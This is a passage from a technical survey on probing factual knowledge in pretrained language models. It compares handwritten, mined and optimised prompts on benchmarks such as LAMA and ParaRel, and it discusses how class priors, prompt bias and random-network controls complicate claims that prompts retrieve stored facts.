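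So an optimised prompt can score higher by steering the model towards the type of answer the database records, such as a noun instead of an adjective or a continent instead of a country. We can't estimate how often this happens from the sample, because Zhong's group kept only facts that at least one method got right.

One remedy is to let the model choose only among the objects that occur in the relation, so that a question about citizenship can't have "Danish" as its answer. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues did this in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) and measured 45.8% for BERT-base with LAMA's original templates, 14.7 points more than with the open word list and not far below OptiPrompt. The comparison is rough because they dropped three relations and many individual facts, and because a shorter list makes guessing easier. Still, answer form probably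 explains a good part of the difference between the handwritten templates and the optimised prompts.

Another remedy is to accept more answers. As Kalo and Fichtel (2022), in *KAMEL*, point out, Barack Obama speaks both English and Indonesian, but LAMA's scoring may accept only one of them. Their benchmark, also called KAMEL, accepts every recorded answer and alternative names such as "USA". It gives the model a few solved examples to demonstrate the format, and then scores its list of answers by

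$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where P is the share of the model's answers that are right and R is the share of the right answers that it gives. If a model lists four languages for Natalie Portman, and three of them are among her five recorded languages, P is 75%, R is 60% and F₁ is 67%.

On this measure, text-continuing models with up to 13 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and OPT models, reached 52.9% on LAMA but only 17.6% on KAMEL. KAMEL scores were low even with more lenient scoring because its facts are harder. It covers 234 relations and includes names of any length, whereas LAMA's single-token answers are mostly well-known places and common words.

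### Different wordings of the same question

Elazar and colleagues restricted the answers to isolate the effect of wording. Their dataset, ParaRel, contains 328 templates for 38 relations, an average of 8.6 per relation. The templates came from LAMA, LPAQA, Wikipedia and the researchers themselves, and experts removed or corrected any that didn't express the relation. In a separate check, annotators agreed in 95.5% of cases that two templates were paraphrases.

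The main measure is consistency. For a relation with n templates, it is the share of template pairs for which the model gives the same answer about the same subject:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{|D_r|} \sum_{d \in D_r} \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{k<l} \mathbf{1}[\hat{o}_k(d) = \hat{o}_l(d)],$$

where ô_k(d) is the model's answer about the subject of fact d with template k. The answer need not be right.

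| Model | Right with LAMA's template | Consistency | Right with every template | Right with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.8% | 58.5% | 27.0% | 63.0% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% | 65.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% | 60.1% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% | 58.8% |
| Always the most common answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% | 23.2% |

For 36% of the facts, whether BERT-large is right depends on the paraphrase. For the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, it correctly predicted Amsterdam with "was born", but Madagascar with "is native to" and Luxembourg with "is a [MASK]-born person". Even when two templates had the same grammatical structure and main words, and differed only in details such as tense, BERT-large's prediction changed about a fifth of the time. Every candidate was a possible object of the relation, so the form of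 the answer can't explain much of this inconsistency.

No template elicited the remaining third of the facts from BERT-large. Elazar and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have not stored much of T-REx. It does suggest that, but all their templates are ordinary sentences, and other kinds of prompts might elicit more. On the other hand, the 65.7% includes lucky guesses, since the model had several chances at each fact.

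BERT-large was more consistent about facts it got right at least once (65.2%) than about the others (48.1%), as one would expect if it had stored some facts and was guessing the rest. Consistency varied by relation, from 92% for "capital of" to 44% for "owned by". *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) extended ParaRel to 45 languages by machine translation and found much lower consistency outside English.

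### Which model knows more?

If a better prompt raised every model's score by the same amount, prompts would affect only the size of the scores, and researchers could still use them to rank models. But the amounts differ. Zhong's group ran the same methods on four models, keeping only facts whose answer is a single token for all of them:

| Model | Handwritten | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt | Training the model's own weights |
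|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 30.6% | 35.6% | 44.6% | 50.8% | 51.9% |
| BERT-large | 32.2% | 36.2% | 44.5% | 52.7% | 54.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23.6% | 29.3% | 38.6% | 47.8% | 52.3% |
| ALBERT | 27.4% | 29.8% | 33.2% | 44.6% | 52.8% |

RoBERTa trails ALBERT by 3.8 points with handwritten templates, but leads by 5.4 with AutoPrompt and 3.2 with OptiPrompt. ALBERT is narrowly ahead again when training changes the models' weights. It isn't obvious which order is correct. RoBERTa's lead with OptiPrompt may not reflect stored facts at all, because RoBERTa also leads by 2.7 points when the same prompt training is applied to networks with random weights. BERT-large stays ahead of RoBERTa throughout, but its lead falls from 8.6 points with handwritten templates to 4.9 with OptiPrompt.

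Better prompts can also widen the measured gap between two models. Jiang's group compared BERT with ERNIE, a model that receives extra information about the people, places and things in a text. ERNIE led by one point with handwritten templates and by 4.2 points with weighted combinations of prompts.

These reversals are not peculiar to optimised prompts. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, used only readable prompts, at least five with the same meaning for each of 32 relations. For each model, they took the worst and the best prompt in every relation:

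| Model | LAMA's templates | Worst prompts | Best prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 39.1% | 23.5% | 46.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 32.3% | 15.6% | 41.4% |
| BART-large | 27.7% | 16.2% | 38.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 24.2% | 11.2% | 33.5% |

BERT-large comes first in every column, but GPT-2 XL with its best prompts scores ten points higher than BERT-large with its worst. On the relation for the languages a person speaks, BERT-large scored from 3.9% to 65.4% depending on the prompt, and BART-large from 0.2% to 71.9%. The order of the models changed with the prompt in 31 of the 32 relations. For "owned by", three different models ranked first across four prompts.

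Cao and colleagues explain this as confounding. People's writing habits shape both the text a model learns from and the prompts experimenters write. A prompt may therefore resemble one model's training text more than another's, and the score then reflects this resemblance as well as the model's knowledge. The same applies to the name used for the subject. BERT-large predicted Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America". When the researchers tried up to five names for each subject, fewer than 40% of the predictions stayed the same in each of the four models.

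Their remedy is to average over prompts and names instead of choosing one of each:

$$P(E \mid do(M = m), R = r) = \sum_{p} \sum_{x} P(p, x)\, P(E \mid m, r, p, x).$$

Here E is the model's performance, m the model, r the relation, p a prompt and x a way of naming the subject and object. The "do" means the formula estimates the effect of switching to model m while everything else stays the same. In practice, Cao and colleagues sampled a few prompts and names and gave them equal weight.

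To test the remedy, they ranked eight models on 1,000 random selections of 20 relations. With a random prompt and name each time, the most frequent ranking of all eight came up in 5.5% of the selections. This share was 25.5% with LAMA's fixed templates and names, and 68.5% with averaging.

A stable ranking can still be a poor measure of stored facts. Averaging lowers a model's score if only one wording elicits a fact, whereas on the lower-bound view one success is enough to count the fact as known. People also still have to choose which prompts to average over. The remedy doesn't cover optimised prompts, which Cao and colleagues left out because training a prompt adds parameters and correlations that their causal model doesn't include.

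### Measurements on newer models

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 chat models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, on questions about facts and mathematics. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, and automatic checks removed those that changed its meaning. The models answered without random sampling, so any difference between answers came from the wording.

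Rewording the questions hardly changed average accuracy. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right with the original wording and 37.4% on average over all wordings. The largest change in average accuracy across all models and benchmarks was 7.3 points. But for 30% of SimpleQA questions, GPT-4.1's result (right, wrong or not attempted) varied with the wording. Gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. For some models, the share of questions answered correctly in at least one wording was as much as 30 points higher than the share answered correctly in the original wording.

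Small Qwen 3 models have the highest rates of conflicting results, about 47%, but these rates are weaker evidence about knowledge than they seem. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had conflicting results on 47% of the SimpleQA questions but got only about 1% of them right, so most of the conflicts must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

The steady averages contrast with the swings of 60 or 70 points that Cao and colleagues found in single relations. The design of the experiments probably explains part of the difference. In LAMA, one template serves up to 1,000 facts, so a bad wording can hurt the results for all of them. Faghih and colleagues paraphrased each question separately, which lets the effects of good and bad wordings average out, and their grading of factual answers didn't depend on the model filling a gap with a single word. Model size also helps, since the larger Qwen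 3 models were more consistent than the smaller ones.

Multiple-choice tests show somewhat larger effects. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that paraphrasing science questions lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B by 6 to 10 points. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded only the wrong options in an easy science test, and accuracy fell by 12% to 13% in models with one to eight billion parameters. Frontier models had smaller but still visible drops.

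All these measurements use questions that a person can read. Zhong's group found that continuous prompts beat handwritten ones by 17 to 24 points on four models from 2018 and 2019. No study seems to have repeated the comparison of handwritten, searched and continuous prompts for facts on models from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the gap in a current model is unknown. Outsiders couldn't run the comparison on a closed model such as GPT-4.1. Recent research on continuous prompts mostly has other aims. For example, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a model to describe such prompts in words.

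## Does an optimised prompt retrieve facts or supply them?

OptiPrompt's lead of 17.5 percentage points over the handwritten templates may not come entirely from facts stored in BERT. OptiPrompt's training data contains none of the test facts, but its facts about other subjects show which answers are common and which names go with which answers. A prompt that encodes these patterns can produce correct answers about people and things on which BERT has stored nothing.

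### What facts about other subjects reveal

About 60% of LAMA's facts about native languages have the answer "French", and 72% of those about continents have the answer "Antarctica". Someone who knows only these proportions (the relation's class prior) can score well without recognising any of the subjects. The subjects' names also help, since a Chevrolet Impala is probably made by Chevrolet and the Ghana Football Association probably belongs to FIFA.

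To see how far such clues go, Zhong and colleagues fitted two simple classifiers to the training facts that Shin's group had collected, without using a language model at all. One gives every subject the answer that was most common in training:

$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{o} P(o \mid r).$$

The other is a Naive Bayes classifier, which also takes account of the tokens w₁, w₂, … in the subject's name s:

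$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{o} P(o \mid r) \prod_{i=1}^{|s|} P(w_i \mid o), \qquad P(w \mid o) = \frac{\text{count}(o, w) + 1}{\sum_{w' \in V} \left(\text{count}(o, w') + 1\right)}.$$

Here count(o, w) is the number of times token w occurs in the names of training subjects with answer o, and V is the vocabulary. Adding 1 to every count prevents a single unfamiliar token from ruling an answer out. (Zhong and colleagues write the factor as P(o | w), but they divide by a sum over words, so it works as the probability of the word given the answer.)

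Suppose 80 of 800 training products come from Honda and 20 from Chevrolet, every name has four tokens, and the token "Chevrolet" occurs in 15 of the Chevrolet names and none of the Honda names. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the probability of this token is 16/30,080 for Chevrolet and 1/30,320 for Honda, a ratio of about 16 to 1. Honda is four times as common, so the class prior alone would favour it, but when the name contains this token, Chevrolet becomes about four times as probable as Honda.

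| Facts | Class prior | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| All 41 relations | 17.3% | 24.6% |
| Each subject has its own object (capitals) | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Many subjects share an object | 23.2% | 28.6% |
| A subject may have several objects | 11.0% | 21.8% |
| "Member of" only | 2.2% | 59.6% |
| "Manufacturer" only | 8.9% | 62.0% |

Always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 17.3%. This is lower than the 22.0% for always giving the most common answer in the test set, because the two answers sometimes differ. Naive Bayes comes within 6.5 points of BERT with handwritten templates, although it was trained only on the training facts. Only the capitals can't be guessed this way, because knowing one country's capital doesn't help you guess another's.

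BERT can also use such shortcuts with a handwritten prompt, and they may not be limited to clues in names. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) mentions a hypothesis that models pick whichever candidate of the right type is most similar to the subject. An optimised prompt may add shortcuts that the model didn't already have.

### Prompts for a network with random weights

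The classifiers show that the patterns exist, but prompt training might fail to pick them up. To test this, Zhong and colleagues ran the same prompt training on networks that had stored no facts. In the random-model control, every weight of BERT is random, so any right answer must come from the facts used to train the prompt. In the random-embeddings control, only the token embeddings are random, and the layers keep their pre-trained weights. BERT uses the same embeddings to turn its final vector into word probabilities, so its output is scrambled as well. Each token still has the same vector wherever it occurs, so the clues in names remain.

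They also trained all the weights of both randomised networks on the facts, to estimate how much a more flexible learner could guess. Averaging their results for the 41 relations gives these scores:

| Random part of BERT-base | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt | Training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.0% | 16.6% | 21.0% |
| Token embeddings | 4.0% | 20.3% | 25.8% |

Zhong's group compared four models on a smaller set of facts. On that set, with a randomly initialised BERT-base, OptiPrompt scores 19.9% and AutoPrompt again scores 0.0%.

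A prompt can get some right answers out of a network with random weights because the network still turns inputs into outputs, and a change to the prompt vectors shifts the output for every subject at once. Training can find vectors that make "French" the top answer whatever the name. Of OptiPrompt's 16.6 points on the random network, 15.9 come from giving the most common training answer. The main exception is the relation for languages a person speaks, where OptiPrompt gets 25.3% right and the most common answer accounts for only 7.3 points. The network answers "English" for some people and "French" for others, and it's unclear whether it is using their names or alternating in roughly the right proportion.

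With random embeddings, more of the right answers come from something other than guessing the most common answer. OptiPrompt scores 42.8% on "applies to jurisdiction", compared with 8.0% for always giving the most common answer. Many subjects in this relation contain the answer, like "Governor of Tasmania", so the pre-trained layers may only need to copy a token, even if its embedding carries no information about its meaning. On the manufacturer relation, the pre-trained BERT gets 85.5% with the handwritten template, but a fully random network gets 70.2% when all its weights are trained. A high score on this relation is therefore weak evidence of stored facts, whichever prompt is used.

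### Why AutoPrompt's zero does not clear it

A score of 0.0% on the random network might suggest that AutoPrompt's strings carry nothing over from their training facts. More likely, the search has nothing to work with there. It can use only the vectors of existing tokens, and in a random network no token has a learned connection to any answer. In the pre-trained BERT, "consecrated" already makes "bishop" more likely, and a search for the most accurate string will find such words. For six relations, AutoPrompt found prompts that elicit the most common training answer for more than 95% of the test subjects:

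| Relation | Prompt | Usual answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | [X] freaking genre orchestra fiction acid [MASK] | jazz | 55.3% |
| Position played | [X] played colors skier ↔ defensive [MASK] | midfielder | 41.7% |
| Position held | [X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated [MASK] | bishop | 27.2% |
| Instrument | [X] playingdrum concertoative electric [MASK] | piano | 23.1% |
| Occupation | [X] supporters studied politicians musician turned [MASK] | politician | 13.6% |
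| Employer | [X] 1987adeNBC computing succeeded [MASK] | IBM | 7.8% |

For "position held", BERT answers "bishop" for every test subject, so its accuracy is the share of subjects for whom "bishop" is the right answer. AutoPrompt's ban on proper nouns and right answers in its prompts didn't prevent this. For example, the filter allowed "politicians" because the right answer is "politician". The six relations together contribute 3.5 of the 11.1 points by which AutoPrompt beats the handwritten templates.

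Readable prompts can have the same effect, even though a reader would not guess it from the wording. The handwritten template for "position held" is "[X] has the position of [MASK]". LPAQA's selection procedure selected "[X] has the position of a [MASK]" instead. The added "a" raises the share of "bishop" among BERT's answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, compared with a true share of 27.3%, and raises accuracy from 8.0% to 16.1%.

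### Easy and hard facts

Zhong's group used the guessers to split LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact is easy if it is predicted correctly by the Naive Bayes classifier or by either of the randomised networks once all the network's weights have been trained.

| Facts | Handwritten | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (10,546) | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| Hard (23,493) | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

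AutoPrompt's lead over the handwritten templates falls from 11.1 points on all facts to 2.4 on the hard ones, while OptiPrompt's falls from 17.5 to 8.7. So AutoPrompt beats the templates mainly on facts that its training data could have supplied, while OptiPrompt keeps about half of its lead on facts that the guessers get wrong. OptiPrompt seems to be better than AutoPrompt at both guessing and retrieving. For example, LAMA records that the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup worked in Oslo. OptiPrompt elicits "Oslo", whereas AutoPrompt elicits "Copenhagen", and the handwritten template and LPAQA both elicit "London", the most common training answer.

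The 8.7 points are still not a count of newly retrieved facts. Four relations (religion, continent, citizenship and genre) contribute 4.0 of them, and for some of these the handwritten template is badly worded. The citizenship template gets none of the hard facts right, while LPAQA's paraphrase gets 31.9% and OptiPrompt 39.0%, so most of OptiPrompt's gain on that relation needs no trained vectors. A better classifier might also be able to guess some of the hard facts, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge.

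Training a prompt can also bias the results in the other direction, by making a stored fact harder to retrieve. Few of the hard facts have the most common answer, since the guessers would have got those right. A prompt that favours that answer therefore does badly on the hard facts, even if BERT has stored them. For the position a sportsperson plays, AutoPrompt gets 100% of the easy facts right and none of the hard ones. When the question is who made the SNES-CD, a games device, LPAQA elicits the correct answer, "Sony", while AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt both elicit "IBM".

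### Why the control score can't simply be subtracted

On the facts used to compare four models, OptiPrompt scores 50.8% with the pre-trained BERT-base and 19.9% with the random one. The difference of 30.9 points is close to the handwritten templates' score of 30.6% on the same facts. If OptiPrompt also guessed 19.9% of the facts with the pre-trained model, it would be retrieving the other 30.9%, and the handwritten templates would already have found nearly everything there was to find.

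This is a mistake, because a fact can be both guessable and stored. Let G be the set of facts that the control gets right and K the set that the model has stored. If the trained prompt succeeds whenever a fact is in either set, then

$$|G \cup K| - |G| = |K| - |G \cap K|.$$

The subtraction removes every stored fact that the prompt could also have supplied. Suppose 60 of 100 people are native speakers of French, and a model has stored the native languages of 42 of them and 28 of the others. A prompt that makes the model answer "French" whenever it has stored nothing will get 60 + 28 = 88 right. A random network that always answers "French" gets 60. Subtracting 60 from 88 leaves 28, although the model has stored 42 + 28 = 70 facts.

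BERT's real scores on native language look much like this. OptiPrompt gets 86.8% with the pre-trained network and 60.1% with the random one, a difference of 26.7 points. Yet the handwritten template, which had no access to training facts, gets 72.2%. If BERT had stored the same share k of the guessable and unguessable facts, OptiPrompt's score would be A = g + (1 − g)k, where g is the control score. Then

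$$k = \frac{A - g}{1 - g} = \frac{0.868 - 0.601}{1 - 0.601} \approx 67\%.$$

This estimate is more sensible, but the assumption behind it is hard to check. A model may well have learned more about French speakers than about speakers of rare languages.

Subtraction can also overestimate how many facts a prompt retrieves. By that method, AutoPrompt retrieves 44.6 − 0.0 = 44.6% of the facts and OptiPrompt only 30.9%, although OptiPrompt does better on both the easy and the hard facts. The zero underestimates how many facts AutoPrompt can get right by guessing when it has a pre-trained network, and OptiPrompt's 19.9% may be too low as well.

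The control is more useful for comparing models. OptiPrompt scores 52.7% with BERT-large, about two points more than with BERT-base. With random weights, the larger network scores slightly lower than the smaller one, at 19.3%, so its advantage probably doesn't come from being better at absorbing patterns from the training facts. Zhong and colleagues suggest that BERT-large stores an extra 1% or 2% of the facts.

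### Control tasks and description length

Researchers had already faced this problem with classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors, for example to label nouns and verbs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word a random label out of 45 and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A classifier can learn such a control task only by memorising words. They called a classifier selective if it does well on the real task and badly on the control task:

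$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On vectors from ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT, a linear classifier labelled 97.2% of words correctly and scored 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two did about equally well on the real task, but the neural network could have got most of its score by memorising. Selectivity is a difference between two scores, like the invalid subtraction above, but Hewitt and Liang use it to compare classifiers, not to count what a model has stored. The method is still standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) includes it in a review of interpretability research.

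Control tasks don't transfer directly to facts. They rely on the same words appearing in training and test texts, so that a classifier can reuse what it has memorised. The subjects in LAMA's test set don't appear in the training data, so if each subject were given a random answer, memorising would not help, and the control would miss the clues in subjects' names. The random-embeddings control avoids this problem by randomising the inputs and keeping the real answers.

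Even for grammar, a prompt can score well on random labels. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompt in place of a classifier to label parts of speech, the prompt scored 74.48% on this control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. A pre-trained network may help with memorising the labels, if only by keeping the words distinct.

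Another approach measures how much a probe has to learn. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. This number reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. One way to calculate it is to have the probe predict each label before training on it, and to add up −log₂ p over all the labels, where p is the probability the probe gave to the right label. If the vectors make the labels easy to predict, the probe soon needs few bits for each new one.

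Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, adapted this to the question of whether training brings out an ability that a model already has or teaches it a new one. Their measure subtracts what the labels would still cost after training:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; n L_{\text{test}},$$

where p_{i−1} is the model's prediction after training on i − 1 examples and L_test is the final model's average cost on new examples. If three labels cost 4, 2 and 1 bits during training and a new label costs 1 bit afterwards, the excess is 7 − 3 = 4 bits. With random labels the expected excess is zero, because memorising them doesn't help with new examples.

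*Bits That Count* (2026) tested the measure on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. It reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough. For facts, however, the class prior could make the measure misleading. Even a network that has stored none of the facts can learn from a handful of examples that the answer is usually "French", which raises its accuracy to 60%. Such a large gain from so little information would look like retrieval. The measure would therefore need relations with evenly distributed answers, or a comparison with a random network.

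### Do better prompts only fit the benchmark better?

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) were more critical than Zhong's group. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, they argued that prompts that seem better are mostly ones whose biases match LAMA's answers. To test this, they built WIKI-UNI, a dataset similar in size to LAMA that covers the same 41 relations but makes every answer within a relation equally frequent. BERT-large with handwritten templates scored 30.4% on LAMA and 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

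BERT's answers hardly changed between LAMA and WIKI-UNI. The five most common correct answers cover 48% of an average relation's facts in LAMA but only 8% in WIKI-UNI, while BERT's five most common predictions covered 58% in LAMA and 52% in WIKI-UNI. When Cao and colleagues hid the subject, as in "[MASK] was born in [MASK]", BERT's predictions still correlated strongly with those for real subjects, at above 0.6 in more than half of the relations.

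They also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a prompt's predictions with the subject hidden and LAMA's correct answers, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was 12.27 for the handwritten templates, 10.40 for LPAQA's mined prompts and 10.27 for AutoPrompt, and accuracy rose in the same order, from 30.4% to 39.5% and 40.4%. In the most striking case, the relation "work location", "[X] used to work in [MASK]" scored 11.0%, while "[X] was born in [MASK]", which asks about something else, scored 40.3%.

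This is good evidence that prompts can score well through bias alone, but it doesn't show that BERT retrieves nothing. Always giving the most common answer would score 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, while BERT scores 16.5%, about ten times as much. BERT may also score lower on WIKI-UNI than on LAMA partly because the facts are harder, since an even distribution requires more facts with rare answers, which BERT is less likely to have learned. A model that guesses only when it hasn't stored the fact would still make similar predictions with and without a subject if there were many facts it didn't know.

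Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, extended the analysis to continuous prompts. They took the vector BERT computes at the gap when the subject is hidden, subtracted it from the vector for the real subject, and converted the result into an answer. The bias can be very strong. With the handwritten template for religion and no subject, BERT gives "Christian" a probability of about 90%. It also gave "Christian" for the Albanians, and changed to "Muslim" after the subtraction. Here are the results for BERT-base, with answers restricted to the right type:

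| Prompts | LAMA, only the prompt's favourite answer | LAMA | LAMA, bias removed | WIKI-UNI | WIKI-UNI, bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 5.2% | 37.1% | 32.4% | 20.0% | 24.2% |
| LPAQA | 6.4% | 38.1% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 13.5% | 43.9% | 33.4% | 20.6% | 24.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 16.5% | 49.7% | 34.1% | 23.1% | 25.7% |

Removing the bias cuts OptiPrompt's lead over the handwritten templates on LAMA from 12.6 points to 1.7. On WIKI-UNI, where bias helps little, the lead was only 3.1 points before the correction. With BERT-large, OptiPrompt keeps a larger lead on LAMA after the correction, 6.4 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that elaborate prompts are not much better at retrieving facts than handwritten ones.

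But the corrected scores do not measure retrieval alone, because the correction also penalises stored facts whose answer the prompt favours. If BERT has stored that somebody's native language is French, subtracting a strong lean towards "French" can push the right answer out of first place. Up to about 90% of the right answers lost through the correction were ones the prompt favoured, which is consistent with either the prompt having supplied them or BERT having stored them.

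Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, tried to reduce the bias by discarding training facts with the two most common answers until neither answer was more frequent than the third. They then trained continuous prompts by P-tuning. The bias became weaker, but accuracy on BERT-base fell from 49.4% to 48.8%. With Prefix-tuning, which adds trained vectors in front of the handwritten template, accuracy fell more, from 47.5% to 42.3%.

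They also tried penalising the bias during training, by rewarding prompts that give plausible answers similar probabilities when the subject is hidden. P-tuning then scored 50.4%, compared with 29.6% for the handwritten templates, and its answers for hidden subjects were more evenly spread than theirs. This counts against the idea that bias explains the whole advantage of trained prompts. But the training directly targeted the measure of bias, and a prompt can produce an even spread for a hidden subject while still favouring common answers for real names.

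### Tracing a single answer

None of these controls shows how BERT arrived at a particular answer. Every prompt that Zhong and colleagues compared elicits "Dutch" as the native language of Jan van Krimpen, and Naive Bayes also predicts it. BERT may have stored the fact, or it may have learned in pre-training that "van" is common in Dutch names. A trained prompt could also have picked up that clue from its training facts. Zhong and colleagues suggest tracing predictions back to individual training examples, which would separate what BERT learned in pre-training from what the prompt added.

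Invented names offer a more direct test, because no model can have stored facts about people who don't exist. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, used them to collect answers that must come from clues in the name or the prompt. They counted an answer as exact recall only if it was correct and stable across paraphrases, showed no sign of relying on such clues, and concerned a subject popular enough on Wikipedia for the model to have plausibly memorised it. They also examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier studies had treated as recalled. The model had probably relied on a shortcut for 510 of them, and 365 concerned subjects so obscure that it was unlikely to have memorised them. Their prompts were all ordinary sentences, but the same test would suit an optimised prompt, which is supplying the answer if it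 elicits "bishop" for invented people as often as for real ones.

In *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025) instead removed the wording from the prompt. They object that even a readable prompt can give away part of the answer. For example, "[X] is elected [MASK]" rules out positions such as professor. Their input is a list of solved examples followed by the test subject, such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", which the model should continue with "1879". Across four open models, this method extracted 61% of facts, compared with 45% for human-written prompts. The method removes hints in the wording, but a long list of examples can still show the model which answers are common.

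*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026) used a more precise control on a different problem. It trained classifiers to predict whether transferring a model's internal state from one run to another would succeed. Transfers of states from early in the model's reasoning succeed more often, so a classifier could score well just by recognising how early a state occurred. The study therefore shuffled the correct labels among states from the same position, which left position as the only clue. All 50 classifiers in the main analysis did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

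The equivalent for facts would be to shuffle the training answers among subjects whose names give similar clues, such as people with French-sounding names, and then train a new prompt. Shuffling would preserve the class prior and the name clues but break the link between each training subject and its answer. If the new prompt did as well as the original on the real test facts, those patterns would be enough to train a prompt that good. Even then, some of its right answers could be facts that BERT had stored, so the test would also need invented names to show what the prompt itself supplies.

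## How much information can a continuous prompt carry?

A prompt can supply facts only if it has room for them. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, choosing a string of five tokens conveys at most

$$5 \times \log_2 30{,}000 \approx 74 \text{ bits},$$

where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Picking one of LAMA's 21,000 candidate words takes about 14 bits. A five-token prompt therefore has room to name a favoured answer such as "jazz", or even five of them. It can't hold the answers to 800 training facts, which would take 800 bits even if every answer were a coin toss between two words. At most, AutoPrompt's strings can select among things BERT already does, such as favouring one answer or copying a word from the subject's name.

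Five vectors for BERT-base contain 3,840 numbers. At 16 bits per number, they hold 61,440 bits, about 800 times as many as five tokens. Listing 800 answers at about 14 bits each would take about 11,500 bits, so OptiPrompt's vectors could in principle store all their training answers five times over.

But this is only an upper limit. It counts every prompt a computer can store, and two vectors that differ in the last digit of one number will usually produce the same answers. The network may also be unable to turn an arbitrary pattern of numbers into a table of names and answers, and gradient descent may never find the vectors that would work best. Researchers therefore have to measure the usable capacity.

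### Storing a text in one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a separate vector for each text to make a frozen model reproduce that text. They put the vector in front of the text and adjusted the vector to make each token as probable as possible, given the vector and the preceding tokens. The training resembles OptiPrompt's, but uses one text instead of a list of facts and up to 5,000 steps instead of 500. They defined capacity as the greatest text length at which the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly.

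They also measured how many bits the vector contributed:

$$C_H = \sum_{t} -\log_2 P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t} -\log_2 P(x_t \mid v, x_{<t}),$$

where v is the vector and x_t is the t-th token of the text. The first sum is the cost of encoding the text with the model alone, and the second is the cost once the model also has the vector.

| Model | Numbers in the vector | Longest book text | Longest random text | Bits gained, books | Bits gained, random |
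|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 tokens | 65 tokens | 396 | 501 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 tokens | 139 tokens | 793 | 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 tokens | 316 tokens | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 tokens | 792 tokens | 4,866 | 4,541 |

A language model can predict part of any ordinary text without the vector, such as "time" after "once upon a". The random texts consist of words drawn from a list of 100,000, so the model must rely almost entirely on the vector. The 792 tokens are therefore a better measure than the 1,568 of how much information the vector carries. This figure is still slightly too high, because many words consist of several tokens and the first token of a word helps the model guess the rest.

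The Llama models' results for the two kinds of text are similar when measured in bits. The vector supplies a roughly fixed amount of information, which is enough to reproduce a longer passage when the text is predictable. Fan fiction published after the models' training gave almost the same figures, so memorised books don't explain the results.

The capacity also depends on the network. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B use vectors of the same size, but the Llama model recovers about twice as many bits from them.

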